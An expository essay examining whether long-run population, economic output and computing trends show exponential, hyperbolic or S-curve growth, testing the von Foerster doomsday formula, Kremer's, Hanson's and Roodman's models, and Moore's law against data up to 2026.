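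A growth curve has a vertical asymptote if its doubling times add up to a finite total. In exponential growth every doubling takes equally long, so the total has no limit. When the speed is A², the doublings take 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 2. When the speed is A × log A, they shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and that sum grows past any limit, though very slowly. If the logarithm is squared, they shrink roughly like 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, which add up to about 1.6. Ord points out that any power of the logarithm above 1 produces an asymptote. The test assumes continuous growth. If progress comes in separate rounds, such as one AI system building the next, an asymptote also requires the rounds to keep getting shorter.

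We can't calculate this sum from data, because it includes levels that nothing has reached yet. Ord concludes that measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out an asymptote without strong assumptions about the form of f.

Suppose the hyperbolic quantity in the table climbs to 100, as the formula predicts, and its growth rate then stops rising. From then on it grows exponentially, doubling every ten days, and it is still finite at year four.

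It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and take faster-than-exponential growth for exponential. Suppose a quantity grows at a constant 35 percent a year plus a feedback term that starts at 0.1 percentage points and rises in proportion to the quantity. After ten years the quantity has grown 36-fold, and its growth rate has risen from 35.1 to 38.6 percent. On a logarithmic scale the record would look almost straight, and most analysts would call it exponential, even though the formula reaches infinity less than seven years later.

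Measuring the exponent can still help. Ord would treat an exponent above 1 as evidence for an asymptote and an exponent below 1 as evidence against it. He would also ask whether the exponent is changing. When the exponent is close to 1, though, small errors in the data can reverse the forecast.

Some physicists use the asymptote as a warning. *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (2011) recalls that demographers ridiculed a formula in which the world's population became infinite. The paper argues that the date when this happens in the formula marks a change of regime and should not be taken at face value, much as infinities in physical theories mark the point where a liquid turns into a gas. This is a fair use of the formula if it fits the data well, but it doesn't show whether growth will then slow down, stop or reverse.

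### Ceilings and bends

For a logistic curve with a ceiling K, the speed of increase is k × A × (1 − A/K). Far below the ceiling, the last factor is close to 1, so growth is almost exponential. The growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. A growth rate that began at 40 percent has fallen only to 36 percent at a tenth of the ceiling, a drop that ordinary noise in the data can hide. At half the ceiling, it has fallen to 20 percent.

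The ceiling of an S-curve fitted to early data may therefore come mostly from the analyst's assumptions. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted S-curves to METR's data on time horizons and forecast that progress would level off soon. Its model fit the data more closely than METR's exponential did, but it also had more adjustable parameters, so the comparison was not rigorous. The forecast levelling-off followed from the model's assumption that progress will plateau unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, the training of AI models to work through problems in steps.

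A change from one exponential to a faster one can cause the opposite error. On a logarithmic scale, Foresight Institute's *Singularity or Bust* describes this change as an upward curve joining two straight lines. Suppose an economy has an old sector of size 100 that grows 2 percent a year and a new sector of size 1 that grows 20 percent a year. The total after t years is 100 × e^(0.02t) + e^(0.2t). The total's growth rate rises even though each sector's growth rate stays constant.

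| Year | Growth rate of the total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 3.0% |
| 20 | 6.8% |
| 30 | 14.4% |
| 40 | 18.7% |
| 50 | 19.8% |

For the first thirty years the growth rate climbs faster and faster, and an analyst could fit a convincing hyperbola to it. The rate then levels off just below 20 percent, because the new sector makes up nearly the whole economy. Such bends may matter a great deal for interpreting history. Sandberg reports that the economist Robin Hanson found that a few successive exponentials fitted the long record of world output better than a hyperbola did.

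Foresight Institute argues that nearly every real mechanism of growth is exponential, and that the super-exponential exceptions come from outside inputs. In financial markets, super-exponential growth usually means a bubble, in which rising prices attract buyers who push prices up further. A measure of technology could rise the same way if investors put in money faster and faster. A rising growth rate is therefore a reason to check whether the inputs are rising too, and how much longer they can.

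### Plotting growth rate against level

Growth curves are often easier to tell apart on a chart with the level, instead of time, on the horizontal axis and the growth rate on the vertical axis. Nielsen (2015), in *Mathematics of Predicting Growth*, shows that a straight line on this chart covers three important cases. If the line is flat, growth is exponential. If it rises, growth has a vertical asymptote. If it falls, growth is logistic, and the ceiling is the level at which the line reaches zero.

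The table gives the formulas for the main curves. Its fourth column shows what happens to the growth rate as the level rises a thousandfold, from 2 to 2,000.

| Type of growth | Speed of increase | Level after time t | Growth rate as the level goes from 2 to 2,000 | Asymptote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (p = 0) | k | A0 + kt | Falls to a thousandth | No |
| Logistic, ceiling K | kA(1 − A/K) | K / (1 + (K/A0 − 1)e^(−kt)) | Halves, if K is 4,000 | No |
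| Exponential (p = 1) | kA | A0 × e^(kt) | Stays the same | No |
| Growth rate rising steadily over time (10%, 20%, 30%) | A × √(2b × ln(A/A0)) | A0 × e^(bt²/2) | Rises about 3-fold, if A0 is 1 | No |
| Double exponential | kA × ln A | A0^(e^(kt)) | Rises 11-fold | No |
| Hyperbolic, p = 1.1 | kA^1.1 | A0 / (1 − t/t*)^10 | Doubles | Yes |
| Hyperbolic, p = 2 | kA² | A0 / (1 − t/t*) | Rises 1,000-fold | Yes |

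The row for p = 1.1 illustrates Ord's warning. Over this range, the growth rate of the p = 1.1 curve rises less than the double exponential's, although only the p = 1.1 curve has an asymptote. The power of A overtakes the logarithm only at far higher levels of A. So a rising line is good evidence that growth is faster than exponential, but not that the curve has an asymptote.

If both axes are logarithmic, the slope of the line is p − 1, which gives a direct estimate of p. A slope of 0 means exponential growth, and a slope of 1 means p = 2. The estimate needs data that cover a wide range of levels. With p = 1.1, the growth rate rises only 7 percent with each doubling, so the increase probably won't be detectable in data that cover only three or four doublings.

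Linear growth, which has no ceiling, also produces a falling line, because a constant yearly gain is an ever smaller share of the total. The line's shape depends on the measure too. For the chess program that gained 50 Elo points a year, the line would fall if we measured growth by its rating, once that was above zero, and stay flat if we measured growth by its odds of winning. Nielsen warns against treating the calculated ceiling as a physical limit even when growth is logistic, because resources may run out before growth reaches it.

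Growth rates calculated from one reading to the next are also noisy, so Nielsen prefers to draw a smooth curve through the data and take its slope. He uses Sweden's population to show that even large swings in the growth rate barely affect the level, so only the general trend matters. However, the fitted curve is least reliable at the end of the record, where a forecaster most needs it.

Measurement errors can also tilt the plot. Suppose the true level rises from 100 to 120, but someone misreads the 100 as 110. The growth rate then appears to be 9 percent instead of 20, and the point moves right because the level looks higher than it was. Many such errors make the line slope downwards, so exponential growth can look logistic. Plotting each growth rate against the average of the two readings used to calculate it removes most of this tilt.

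AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* applies this method to the world economy. Its chart plots doubling time against the logarithm of world output, with dates shown only as labels. Growth rates in the data range over five orders of magnitude and rise roughly in proportion to the size of the economy, which would put p close to 2.

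## Checking the claim against population and economic output

The history of world population also shows a growth exponent close to 2. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Actual population kept up with the curve for about thirty years, but when that date came, population was growing more slowly than it had in 1960.

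### The doomsday formula

Fruit flies in a milk bottle follow an S-curve, because more flies means less food for each. Von Foerster and his co-authors thought that people might do the opposite, since they can communicate and cooperate. A larger population could form larger coalitions against the hazards of nature, so its growth rate would rise with its size. Their best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

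where N is the number of people and t is the year. The power of 0.99 corresponds to a growth exponent of about 2. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was 7 percent.

The exact day was a joke, but the formula was serious enough to check. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the original paper gives a margin of five and a half years either way.

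| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |
| July 2026 | about 480 billion | 8.3 billion |

The actual population figures come from FRED's *Population, Total for World* for 1960, Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) for 1980, Worldometer's *World population* for 2000 and 2020, and Statistics Times' *World population* for the last date. Even if the asymptote moves to 2032, the latest date within the margin of error, the formula gives about 31 billion people for July 2026, which is still far too high.

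For a long time, though, population was ahead of the curve, as Stuart Umpleby correctly reported in *Science* in 1987 in "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The growth rate gave a much earlier warning than the population level did. To stay on the curve, population had to grow by an average of 1.6 percent a year in the 1960s, 1.9 percent in the 1970s and 2.4 percent in the 1980s. By Kremer's figures, it grew by 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 percent. By 1990 the growth rate had been falling for two decades, but population was still about 6 percent higher than the formula predicted.

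World population growth peaked in 1963, at 2.3 percent according to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* and 2.1 percent in the World Bank series on FRED, *Population Growth for World*. Statistics Times puts it at 0.83 percent in 2026. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick suggest that world fertility may also have fallen below the replacement level, the number of children that keeps a population steady, for the first time in 2026. Their paper is summarised in Chinese in 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平* (2026). They expect population to peak at 9 billion in 2056, whereas the US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092.

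The 1960 paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady by cutting the average family to just above two children. Cohen is therefore a little unfair to complain that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, reads the proposal as a sign that von Foerster never expected population to reach the asymptote. The 1960 paper named the right variable, family size, but assumed that changing it would be "extraordinarily difficult". By 2025 the average had fallen to 2.24 children per woman without any worldwide control mechanism.

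### Why more people might mean faster growth

Von Foerster and colleagues offered little explanation of why a larger population should grow faster, but the economist Michael Kremer supplied one. A population twice as large has twice as many potential inventors. Everyone can use what they invent, and an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If each person is equally likely to have a good idea however large the population is, technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people.

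Better technology in turn supports more people. Kremer assumes, following the economist Thomas Malthus, that population grows until income per person falls back to the level at which births and deaths balance. Land is fixed, so doubling the number of farmers less than doubles the harvest. If land accounts for a third of the value of output, technology that is 1 percent better can support about 3 percent more people. Put together,

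growth rate of technology = g × N

growth rate of population = 3 × g × N

where g measures how inventive each person is. A growth rate proportional to N means a growth exponent of 2.

To test this, Kremer assembled population estimates from one million BC, when there were perhaps 125,000 people, to 1990, when there were 5.3 billion. He compared the population growth rate in each of 37 periods with the population at the start of that period. In the fitted line, annual growth is 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people. The line passes almost exactly through zero, as the theory requires, and accounts for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. When Kremer let growth depend on any power of population, his estimates were equivalent to growth exponents between 1.9 and 2.4.

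If annual growth rises by 0.52 percentage points for each billion people, the 1960 population of 3 billion should have grown by about 1.6 percent a year, which puts the asymptote 63 years later, in 2023. This is close to von Foerster's date but doesn't independently confirm it, because both fits describe the same population history.

Kremer's model also contains a reason for the growth to stop. He assumes that population takes time to respond to better technology, so as technology improves faster and faster, population eventually can't keep up and income per person rises. At low incomes, richer people have more surviving children, but at high incomes they have fewer, partly because time spent on children costs more in lost wages. Growth therefore slows because people become rich, not because they run out of food or space. This fits what happened well, but Kremer published it thirty years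 after the population growth rate peaked.

### Five regions cut off from one another

A single history of the world can't show whether population drove technology or a third cause drove both. To separate these, Kremer used something closer to an experiment. Around 10,000 BC, at the end of the last ice age, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several inhabited regions. If more people produce more ideas, technology should have advanced fastest in the largest regions during the millennia without contact.

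| Region | Land area (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | none | 0 |

The regions rank in the same order by technology as by size. The Americas had cities, agriculture and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunters and gatherers. The Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower that mainlanders used, and had lost the skill of making bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that if size made no difference, the four regions that still had people would have had a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order.

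This is the best evidence in the paper that population causes technological change, but it covers only five cases. A bigger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking even if the number of inventors had no effect. Kremer's model also fits the population densities less well than it fits the ranking. To reproduce the Old World's density in 1500, it needs an effect of population on growth about six times as large as the one he measured in the world data. Even then it predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of the actual figure. He suggests that differences in land quality or dates of separation may explain part of the gap, and concedes that his simple equations may also contribute to it.

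### World output and the retreating asymptote

Economic output is closer than population to what people mean by progress. The usual long series comes from the economist Brad DeLong (1998), who combined Kremer's population figures with estimates of income per person. The income estimates for the years since 1820 were compiled by the economic historian Angus Maddison. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling took in a later version of the series. Starting from the year 0, world output took roughly 1,000 years to double, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975. The next one took 20 years, and the one after that has taken longer.

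If each doubling after 1975 had taken half as long as the one before, output would have become infinite in 1990. Nielsen's hyperbola for world output since AD 1 reaches infinity even sooner, in 1979, and his hyperbola for population does so in 2044. Nielsen says that both quantities began growing more slowly than their hyperbolas around 1950 but are "still close" to them. This is hard to defend for output, because since 1979 his formula has had no value for output to be close to.

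The physicists Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had already peaked when they wrote *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001). They fitted similar formulas to population, world output and stock-market indices, including an American index going back to 1790. A simple fit to population put the asymptote in 2078, but the data allowed a wide range of dates. An asymptote in 2050 fit recent centuries better than one in 2030 but fit the early centuries worse. After adding waves that grow shorter as the asymptote approaches, they estimated its date as 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and the economy.

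They treat the asymptote as a change of regime, and take the peak in population growth around 1970 as a sign that the change has already begun. The peak came 80 years early, which is only 4 percent of the 2,000 years they studied. But almost any outcome fits this reading, because rising growth rates count as the approach to the asymptote and falling ones as its rounding-off.

The estimated date also moves later as growth slows. With a growth exponent of 2, the number of years left until the asymptote is 1 divided by the annual growth rate. Growth of 2.1 percent in 1963 gave a date of 2010, 1.39 percent in 2000 gave 2072, and 0.83 percent in 2026 gives 2147, which is 137 years later than the 1963 estimate. A forecaster who updates the growth rate but keeps the exponent at 2 will still predict an asymptote as long as growth is positive.

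### Hanson's successive exponentials

The same history may contain no hyperbola at all. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson described two million years of world output with three periods of exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. The human economy doubled about every 225,000 years during the hunting era and about every 900 years during the farming era, and it has doubled about every 15 years under industry. In this model, growth accelerates only while a faster mode is replacing a slower one.

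Hanson's model treats steady growth as normal, so a century without further acceleration is less puzzling under it than under a hyperbolic model. But if a fourth growth mode is as much faster than industry as industry was than farming, the economy might suddenly begin doubling many times a year. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson says the model points to a change within about a century, when the economy would switch in less than five years to doubling every month or faster. Growth would then be vertical in the sense that people could not respond in time, although output would not approach infinity at a finite date.

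The forecast is based on two earlier transitions, and its numbers depend on how one interprets them. The industrial economy doubles every 15 years, 60 times as fast as the farming economy did, and another 60-fold speed-up would mean a doubling time of three months. But Hanson argues in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* that the industrial transition is unfinished and that the economy is slowly approaching a doubling time of six years. The farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the same speed-up from a six-year doubling time would reduce it to nine days.

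The six-year doubling time is the part of the model that recent data can test, and so far the data don't support it. Doubling every six years requires growth of about 12 percent a year, but since 1975 the doubling time of world output has lengthened from 15 years to more than 20. A defender could drop the six-year figure and keep the three modes, which fit history more closely than a hyperbola does. That closer fit is less impressive, though, because the modes need more adjustable numbers. Hanson himself calls the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor".

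### Roodman's model with luck built in

Most of these fits treat history as a smooth curve plus errors. The Black Death then appears as a point below the curve, with no effect on the values predicted for the next century. But if people produce ideas, losing a third of Europe's population should also have slowed later growth.

David Roodman, then an adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, built a model that allows for this in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). Output grows at a rate that depends on its level, as in the equation with the growth exponent, but random shocks also push it up or down. Growth continues from the new level after each shock, so a negative shock can delay later growth. The model therefore produces a range of possible histories instead of one curve. Roodman fitted it to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In the median simulated future, output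 reaches infinity in 2047.

Because the model gives probabilities, we can also use it to identify unusual periods in history. Growth in recent decades has been slower than the model predicts for an economy of this size. The model attributes the slowdown to chance, which implies that growth should recover. If the slowdown has a lasting cause, such as a permanent fall in birth rates, the projected date of 2047 is too early. Roodman did not believe in infinite output and took the result as a sign that the economic system is unstable over long periods.

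### How much history the fits contain

Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that their method would have worked long before 1960. They said Charlemagne could have used the evidence of his time to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If that were true, their curve would be far more informative than Modis's chart of milestones, which pointed to 1800 when drawn as of 1800.

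The claim depends on the world's population in AD 1, which nobody knows. The doomsday formula gives 95 million, Kremer's source gives 170 million, and Johansen and Sornette quote about 300 million. With a growth exponent of 2, the reciprocal of population falls in a straight line, so two population figures are enough to find the asymptote. The table shows the asymptote date someone in 1800 would have calculated from each AD 1 estimate and Kremer's figure of 900 million for 1800.

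| Population in AD 1 | Asymptote calculated in 1800 |
|---|---|
| 95 million | 2013 |
| 170 million | 2219 |
| 300 million | 2700 |

A threefold uncertainty about the Roman era therefore moves the date by almost seven centuries. The estimates of early output are even weaker, because they also depend on a guess about income. DeLong compared his population figures with those of other scholars, but in a version hosted by Equitable Growth he warns that agreement doesn't mean the estimates are correct, "just that they are roughly the same".

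In *Does economic history point toward a singularity* (2020), Oxford researcher Ben Garfinkel argues that the data before modern times are too unreliable to show steady acceleration, and that the industrial revolution accounts for much of the apparent fit. Growth might have been slow for thousands of years, risen sharply over a few centuries for reasons specific to that period, and then stabilized.

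Kremer's table gives this objection some support. Between 4000 and 3000 BC, population doubled from 7 to 14 million, a growth rate of about 0.07 percent a year. In the first thousand years AD it grew by only 0.04 percent a year, although it started 24 times as large. Kremer's fitted line predicts 0.004 percent for the earlier period and 0.09 percent for the later one. These errors hardly affect his 92 percent, because growth was below 0.3 percent a year in every period before 1700 and reached 2 percent in the 1960s. The score therefore depends mostly on how well the line fits the last 250 years of a million-year record.

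Kremer answers that random errors in the early figures tilt the fitted line downwards, so they should hide acceleration rather than create it. He adds that the trend is visible before industrialization if the spans are long enough. Population growth averaged less than 0.001 percent a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037 percent from then until AD 1, and 0.073 percent from AD 1 to 1600. This is good evidence that growth sped up, but three averages are too few to distinguish hyperbolic growth from a switch from a hunting growth mode to a farming one.

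Throwing out the early data doesn't necessarily help the critics, because it also removes one of the main pieces of evidence against continuous acceleration, the slow growth of the first millennium AD. Replying to Garfinkel, Roodman accepted that the data are so bad that "fancy math" may offer little more insight than verbal debate. He also pointed out that if a model is just a curve plus errors, every curve fits.

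Growth was far faster in 1960 than in 1700, and faster in 1700 than in the Stone Age, so no single exponential can explain the long record. The record isn't enough to tell whether growth sped up continuously, and the dates fitted to it have little value.

### What broke after 1960

The best-known explanation for the halt comes from *1960* (Alexander, 2019), a blog post by the psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander. He argues that more people produced more technology and more technology supported more people, until rich societies stopped using their added wealth to raise more children. In the post's full title, he writes that the singularity "was cancelled" in 1960. If he is right, the hyperbola described a real feedback loop until the link between wealth and population growth broke. Alexander calls the post "very speculative", especially its later parts.

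There is some reason to doubt that the loop is broken for good. Kremer's table shows no population growth between 200 and 400, and a small decline between 1200 and 1400, after which growth reached new highs. His statistical tests found only weak evidence of a break around 1970. But Kremer thought the recent slowdown was different in kind. Plagues, wars and collapsing empires caused the earlier ones, while rising incomes caused this one, and higher incomes are not expected to pass the way a plague does.

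Falling birth rates explain the population record well, but they explain the output record less well. Output doubled between 1960 and 1975, growing about 4.6 percent a year, and doubled again between 1975 and 1995, growing about 3.5 percent a year. Population growth fell only from about 2.0 to 1.8 percent over the same time, so most of the first slowdown in output was in income per person. Fewer births could hardly have caused it by reducing the number of researchers, since a child born in 1965 would not have been doing research in 1975.

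The simple version of the loop has a larger problem. It makes the growth rate of technology proportional to population, which is now about 2.7 times what it was in 1960. Technology should therefore be improving 2.7 times as fast, and growth in income per person should have sped up too. Kremer saw the same problem in the data up to 1990 and considered a version, proposed by the economist Charles Jones, in which each advance raises the level of technology by a smaller proportion as the level rises. In that version, technology grows steadily only if population does too. The loop is then weaker in two places, because wealth no longer produces more people and a given number of people no longer produces the same rate of progress.

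Machines that do research could make the number of researchers rise with economic output again, because a factory could add researchers as fast as it could build computers. Alexander suggests that AI might allow an economy to convert money into researchers directly, without waiting for people to be born and grow up. AI Impacts similarly reasons that for the economy to double in much less than 10 to 20 years, fertility would have to change radically, unless machine intelligence can substitute for human labour.

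Whether growth would then accelerate depends on the second link, because more researchers might run into harder problems. The historical record is little help in measuring how far the harder problems would offset the added researchers, because for almost all of it every researcher was a person, and the number of researchers could grow no faster than people could raise and train new ones.

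## Checking the claim against individual technologies

World output combines thousands of technologies, so it can obscure rapid progress in a few of them. Individual technologies have clearer units, such as miles per hour or transistors per chip, and their records are usually better than those for the Roman economy. Forecasters have been extending these technologies' curves for decades, and at least one forecast said a curve would become vertical by a date that has already passed.

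In 1961 the American rocket engineer and science-fiction writer G. Harry Stine predicted that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982". His essay *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* joins the top speeds of successive kinds of transport into one curve. A person can run at about 10 mph, and a horse gallops at 30. Trains went from 10 mph in 1830 to 128 mph in 1905. Planes went from 30 mph in 1903 to 500 mph in the late 1930s and twice the speed of sound in the early 1950s, and by 1961 uncrewed rockets had escaped Earth's gravity. The curve bent upwards even on a logarithmic scale, so Stine extended it to a vertical asymptote.

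According to Stine, US Air Force officers drew the curve in 1953 and correctly predicted that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957, when Sputnik did. collectSPACE's *Artemis II crew flew fast, earned patch* (2026) gives the crewed speed record as 24,791 mph, set by Apollo 10 in May 1969. The record had doubled about every eight years between 1905 and 1969. At that pace it would now be above 2 million mph, but the Artemis II crew reached 24,664 mph on their return from the Moon in April 2026, slightly less than Apollo 10.

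Top speeds have risen more for uncrewed vehicles. NASA (2025) reports that the Parker Solar Probe reached 430,000 mph in December 2024 and has equalled that speed several times since. This is about 17 times as fast as the first probes to leave Earth, in 1959, or a doubling every 16 years. But the probe gets most of its speed by falling towards the Sun, so its speed is weak evidence of progress in engines.

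In a passage from *The Spike* that he posted to a mailing list in 1997, Broderick called Stine's trends "idle curves" that joined four or five unrelated histories. That is fair, but energy better explains why the speed curve held only until the 1960s. At ordinary speeds, going twice as fast takes four times the energy, and near the speed of light the energy needed rises without limit. Broderick calculates that a 100-ton ship at 99.99 percent of the speed of light would carry the energy of more than 220 million megatons of TNT (the standard formula gives about 150 million). Stine's vertical forecast for speed therefore depended on another of his vertical forecasts, that one person would control as much energy as the whole Sun by 1981.

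### Two centuries of computing

Computing is the best case for acceleration. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared 253 devices, from the abacus to the personal computers of 2006, with a person working by hand. A person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds has one unit of computing power. Nordhaus measured early machines by their speed of addition and later ones by standard sets of tasks. The inflation-adjusted cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion between 1850 and 2006.

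Nearly all of that fall came after the Second World War. Before the war, the best machines were 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The table shows how long the cost of a calculation took to halve, based on Nordhaus's rates of decline.

| Period | Years for the cost of computing to halve |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | More than 100 |
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 |
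| 1985–1995 | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 |

These times drop suddenly around 1945, lengthen for forty years, drop again around 1985 and then lengthen slightly. If acceleration were smooth, they would shrink from row to row. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown between the two drops. The cost still fell faster after 1980 than between 1945 and 1980, so the record as a whole shows acceleration, but it came in two sudden steps.

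Kurzweil's account of the same history is different. He has a doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, or about thirteen in total, while Nordhaus's rates give about four, nearly all of them after 1945. Nordhaus warns that the figures from before 1945 may contain large errors, so both accounts are uncertain, but the bend in Kurzweil's line depends on those years. The blog post *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) also says the world wars made no meaningful difference to the long-run trend, whereas Nordhaus's statistical test puts the biggest break in 1944.

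Measured growth also depends on the choice of tasks. Between 1992 and 2002, performance per dollar grew 62 percent a year on Nordhaus's measure but 52 percent on WorldBench, a test for personal computers. In another comparison, two tests of the same 30 machines over eleven months gave growth rates of 38 and 24 percent. Differences this large could hide a modest change of pace from one decade to the next, or make one appear where there was none.

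### Six trends and four curves

In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested for acceleration more formally. They used six series that Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee had compiled on how much information people could store, how fast they could send it and how fast they could calculate with it, each measured both with and without regard to cost. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. The researchers kept only the record-breaking points, so they didn't have to track every machine that fell short of the record.

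They first fitted a family of curves that includes both exponential and hyperbolic growth, then tested whether the growth exponent p was 1, the value for exponential growth. In all six series, p was above 1 by a statistically significant margin, so a single exponential does not fit. They also allowed for correlated errors in neighbouring years, which a simpler analysis would have missed.

Nagy and colleagues then compared the hyperbola with Kurzweil's double exponential and with a pair of ordinary exponentials joined at a date fitted to the data. They scored each curve on how closely it fitted, with a penalty for every adjustable number. The joined exponentials scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four. But the differences were too small to show which curve was best, even though the curves diverge widely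 after the data end. The estimated dates of the hyperbola's asymptotes had such wide margins of error that they considered the dates useless.

The joined exponentials deserve more weight than the paper gives them. Nagy and colleagues dislike them because a trend that breaks once can break again, and the fit can't predict when. That is a valid objection to forecasting with them, but as a description of the past, one sharp break is close to Nordhaus's finding of a break in 1944. Such a break would also make any hyperbola fitted to the whole century look good. The six series also end in the early 2000s, when computing was improving at close to its fastest rate.

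The paper's appendix offers a possible mechanism, in which an innovation needs many separate parts and is finished only when the slowest part is. Under some further assumptions, the statistics of the slowest part produce the same family of curves, with an asymptote if there is a date by which every part is certain to be ready. Other equally allowable cases produce exponential or slower growth, so the mechanism is compatible with acceleration but gives no independent reason to expect it.

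### One S-curve on top of another

Kurzweil explains the long trend by saying that a new method takes over as the old one's S-curve flattens. Stine had described the same pattern in vehicles forty years earlier. Every new kind of transport sped up sharply and then levelled off, and a new device always took the speed record higher. Stine was right about the pattern, but no new device took over from the rocket for carrying people.

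A stack of S-curves can accelerate, grow at a steady rate or slow down. Suppose each technology improves performance tenfold before it levels off. If a new one takes over every ten years, the combined curve grows tenfold per decade, or 26 percent a year, which is ordinary exponential growth. If the intervals between takeovers are 20 years, then 10, then 5, and keep halving, the curve has a vertical asymptote after 40 years. If the intervals lengthen from 10 years to 15 and then 22, growth slows. The claim that technology accelerates can therefore be checked by measuring the size of each improvement and the time between takeovers.

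Three findings would count against the claim: a technology that has levelled off for decades with no successor, successors that arrive at longer intervals, or successors that each add a smaller multiple. The top speed of crewed travel fits the first. The evidence from computing is less clear. Nordhaus dates electromechanical machines from 1902, relays from 1939, vacuum tubes from 1942, transistors from 1956 and microprocessors from 1971. The gaps are 37, 3, 14 and 15 years, and the microprocessor has had no successor on that list in the 55 years since.

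The microprocessor era contains many smaller S-curves, such as new materials, new transistor shapes and the move to chips that do thousands of calculations at once, and a defender of Kurzweil can point to them. But someone who decides afterwards what counts as a separate S-curve has as much freedom as someone choosing milestones for a chart. A fairer test would be to choose the measure in advance and set a date by which the successor technology must have raised it.

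### Moore's law in 2026

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised his estimate of the doubling time to two years. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Doubling that count every two years gives 218 billion in 2024 and 436 billion in 2026.

By Nvidia's figures, its Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion transistors and its Rubin processor of 2026 has 336 billion. Blackwell was almost exactly on schedule, and Rubin is only about nine months late. But each processor joins two large pieces of silicon in one package. A single piece of Rubin has 168 billion transistors, which is almost three years behind schedule.

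The transistors themselves are shrinking much more slowly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, began mass production with its 2-nanometre process in late 2025. It says the process fits at least 15 percent more transistors into the same area, for a typical design, than its improved 3-nanometre process from two years earlier. At 15 percent every two years, density takes about ten years to double.

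The number of transistors in a package still roughly follows Moore's law, but the number in a given area has fallen far behind it. Kurzweil's supporters can fairly say that a new method, joining several chips, took over when shrinking slowed. But joining chips has not shortened the doubling time. The step from Blackwell to Rubin implies a doubling time of nearly three years.

Kurzweil himself measured calculating speed per dollar, and there the shortfall is larger. His curve implied that from about 2015 this measure would double more than once a year. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI found that it doubled about every two and a half years across 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. Special circuits for AI calculations have improved faster than those for general arithmetic, so this finding understates what an AI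 developer gets for a dollar. Even so, it is strong evidence against steadily shortening doubling times in general-purpose hardware.

### The same growth from more researchers

Even the steady part of Moore's law has required more and more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, 2020) compares the growth rates of several technologies with the amount of research behind them. It divides research spending by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. For chips, that number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor density kept doubling about every two years. Each researcher in 2014 was therefore contributing an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in 1971.

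In the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity has grown more slowly than it did then. Bloom and colleagues calculate that research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or by half about every 13 years. At that rate, the country would have to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

These findings and Kurzweil's charts can both be true of the same chips. The table assumes exactly one doubling every two years and uses the 18-fold increase in research.

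| Measure for chips | Change from 1971 to 2014 |
|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | Up about 3 million-fold |
| Growth rate | No change |
| Research effort | Up 18-fold |
| Growth rate per researcher | Down to an eighteenth |
| Transistors added per chip each year, per researcher | Up about 165,000-fold |

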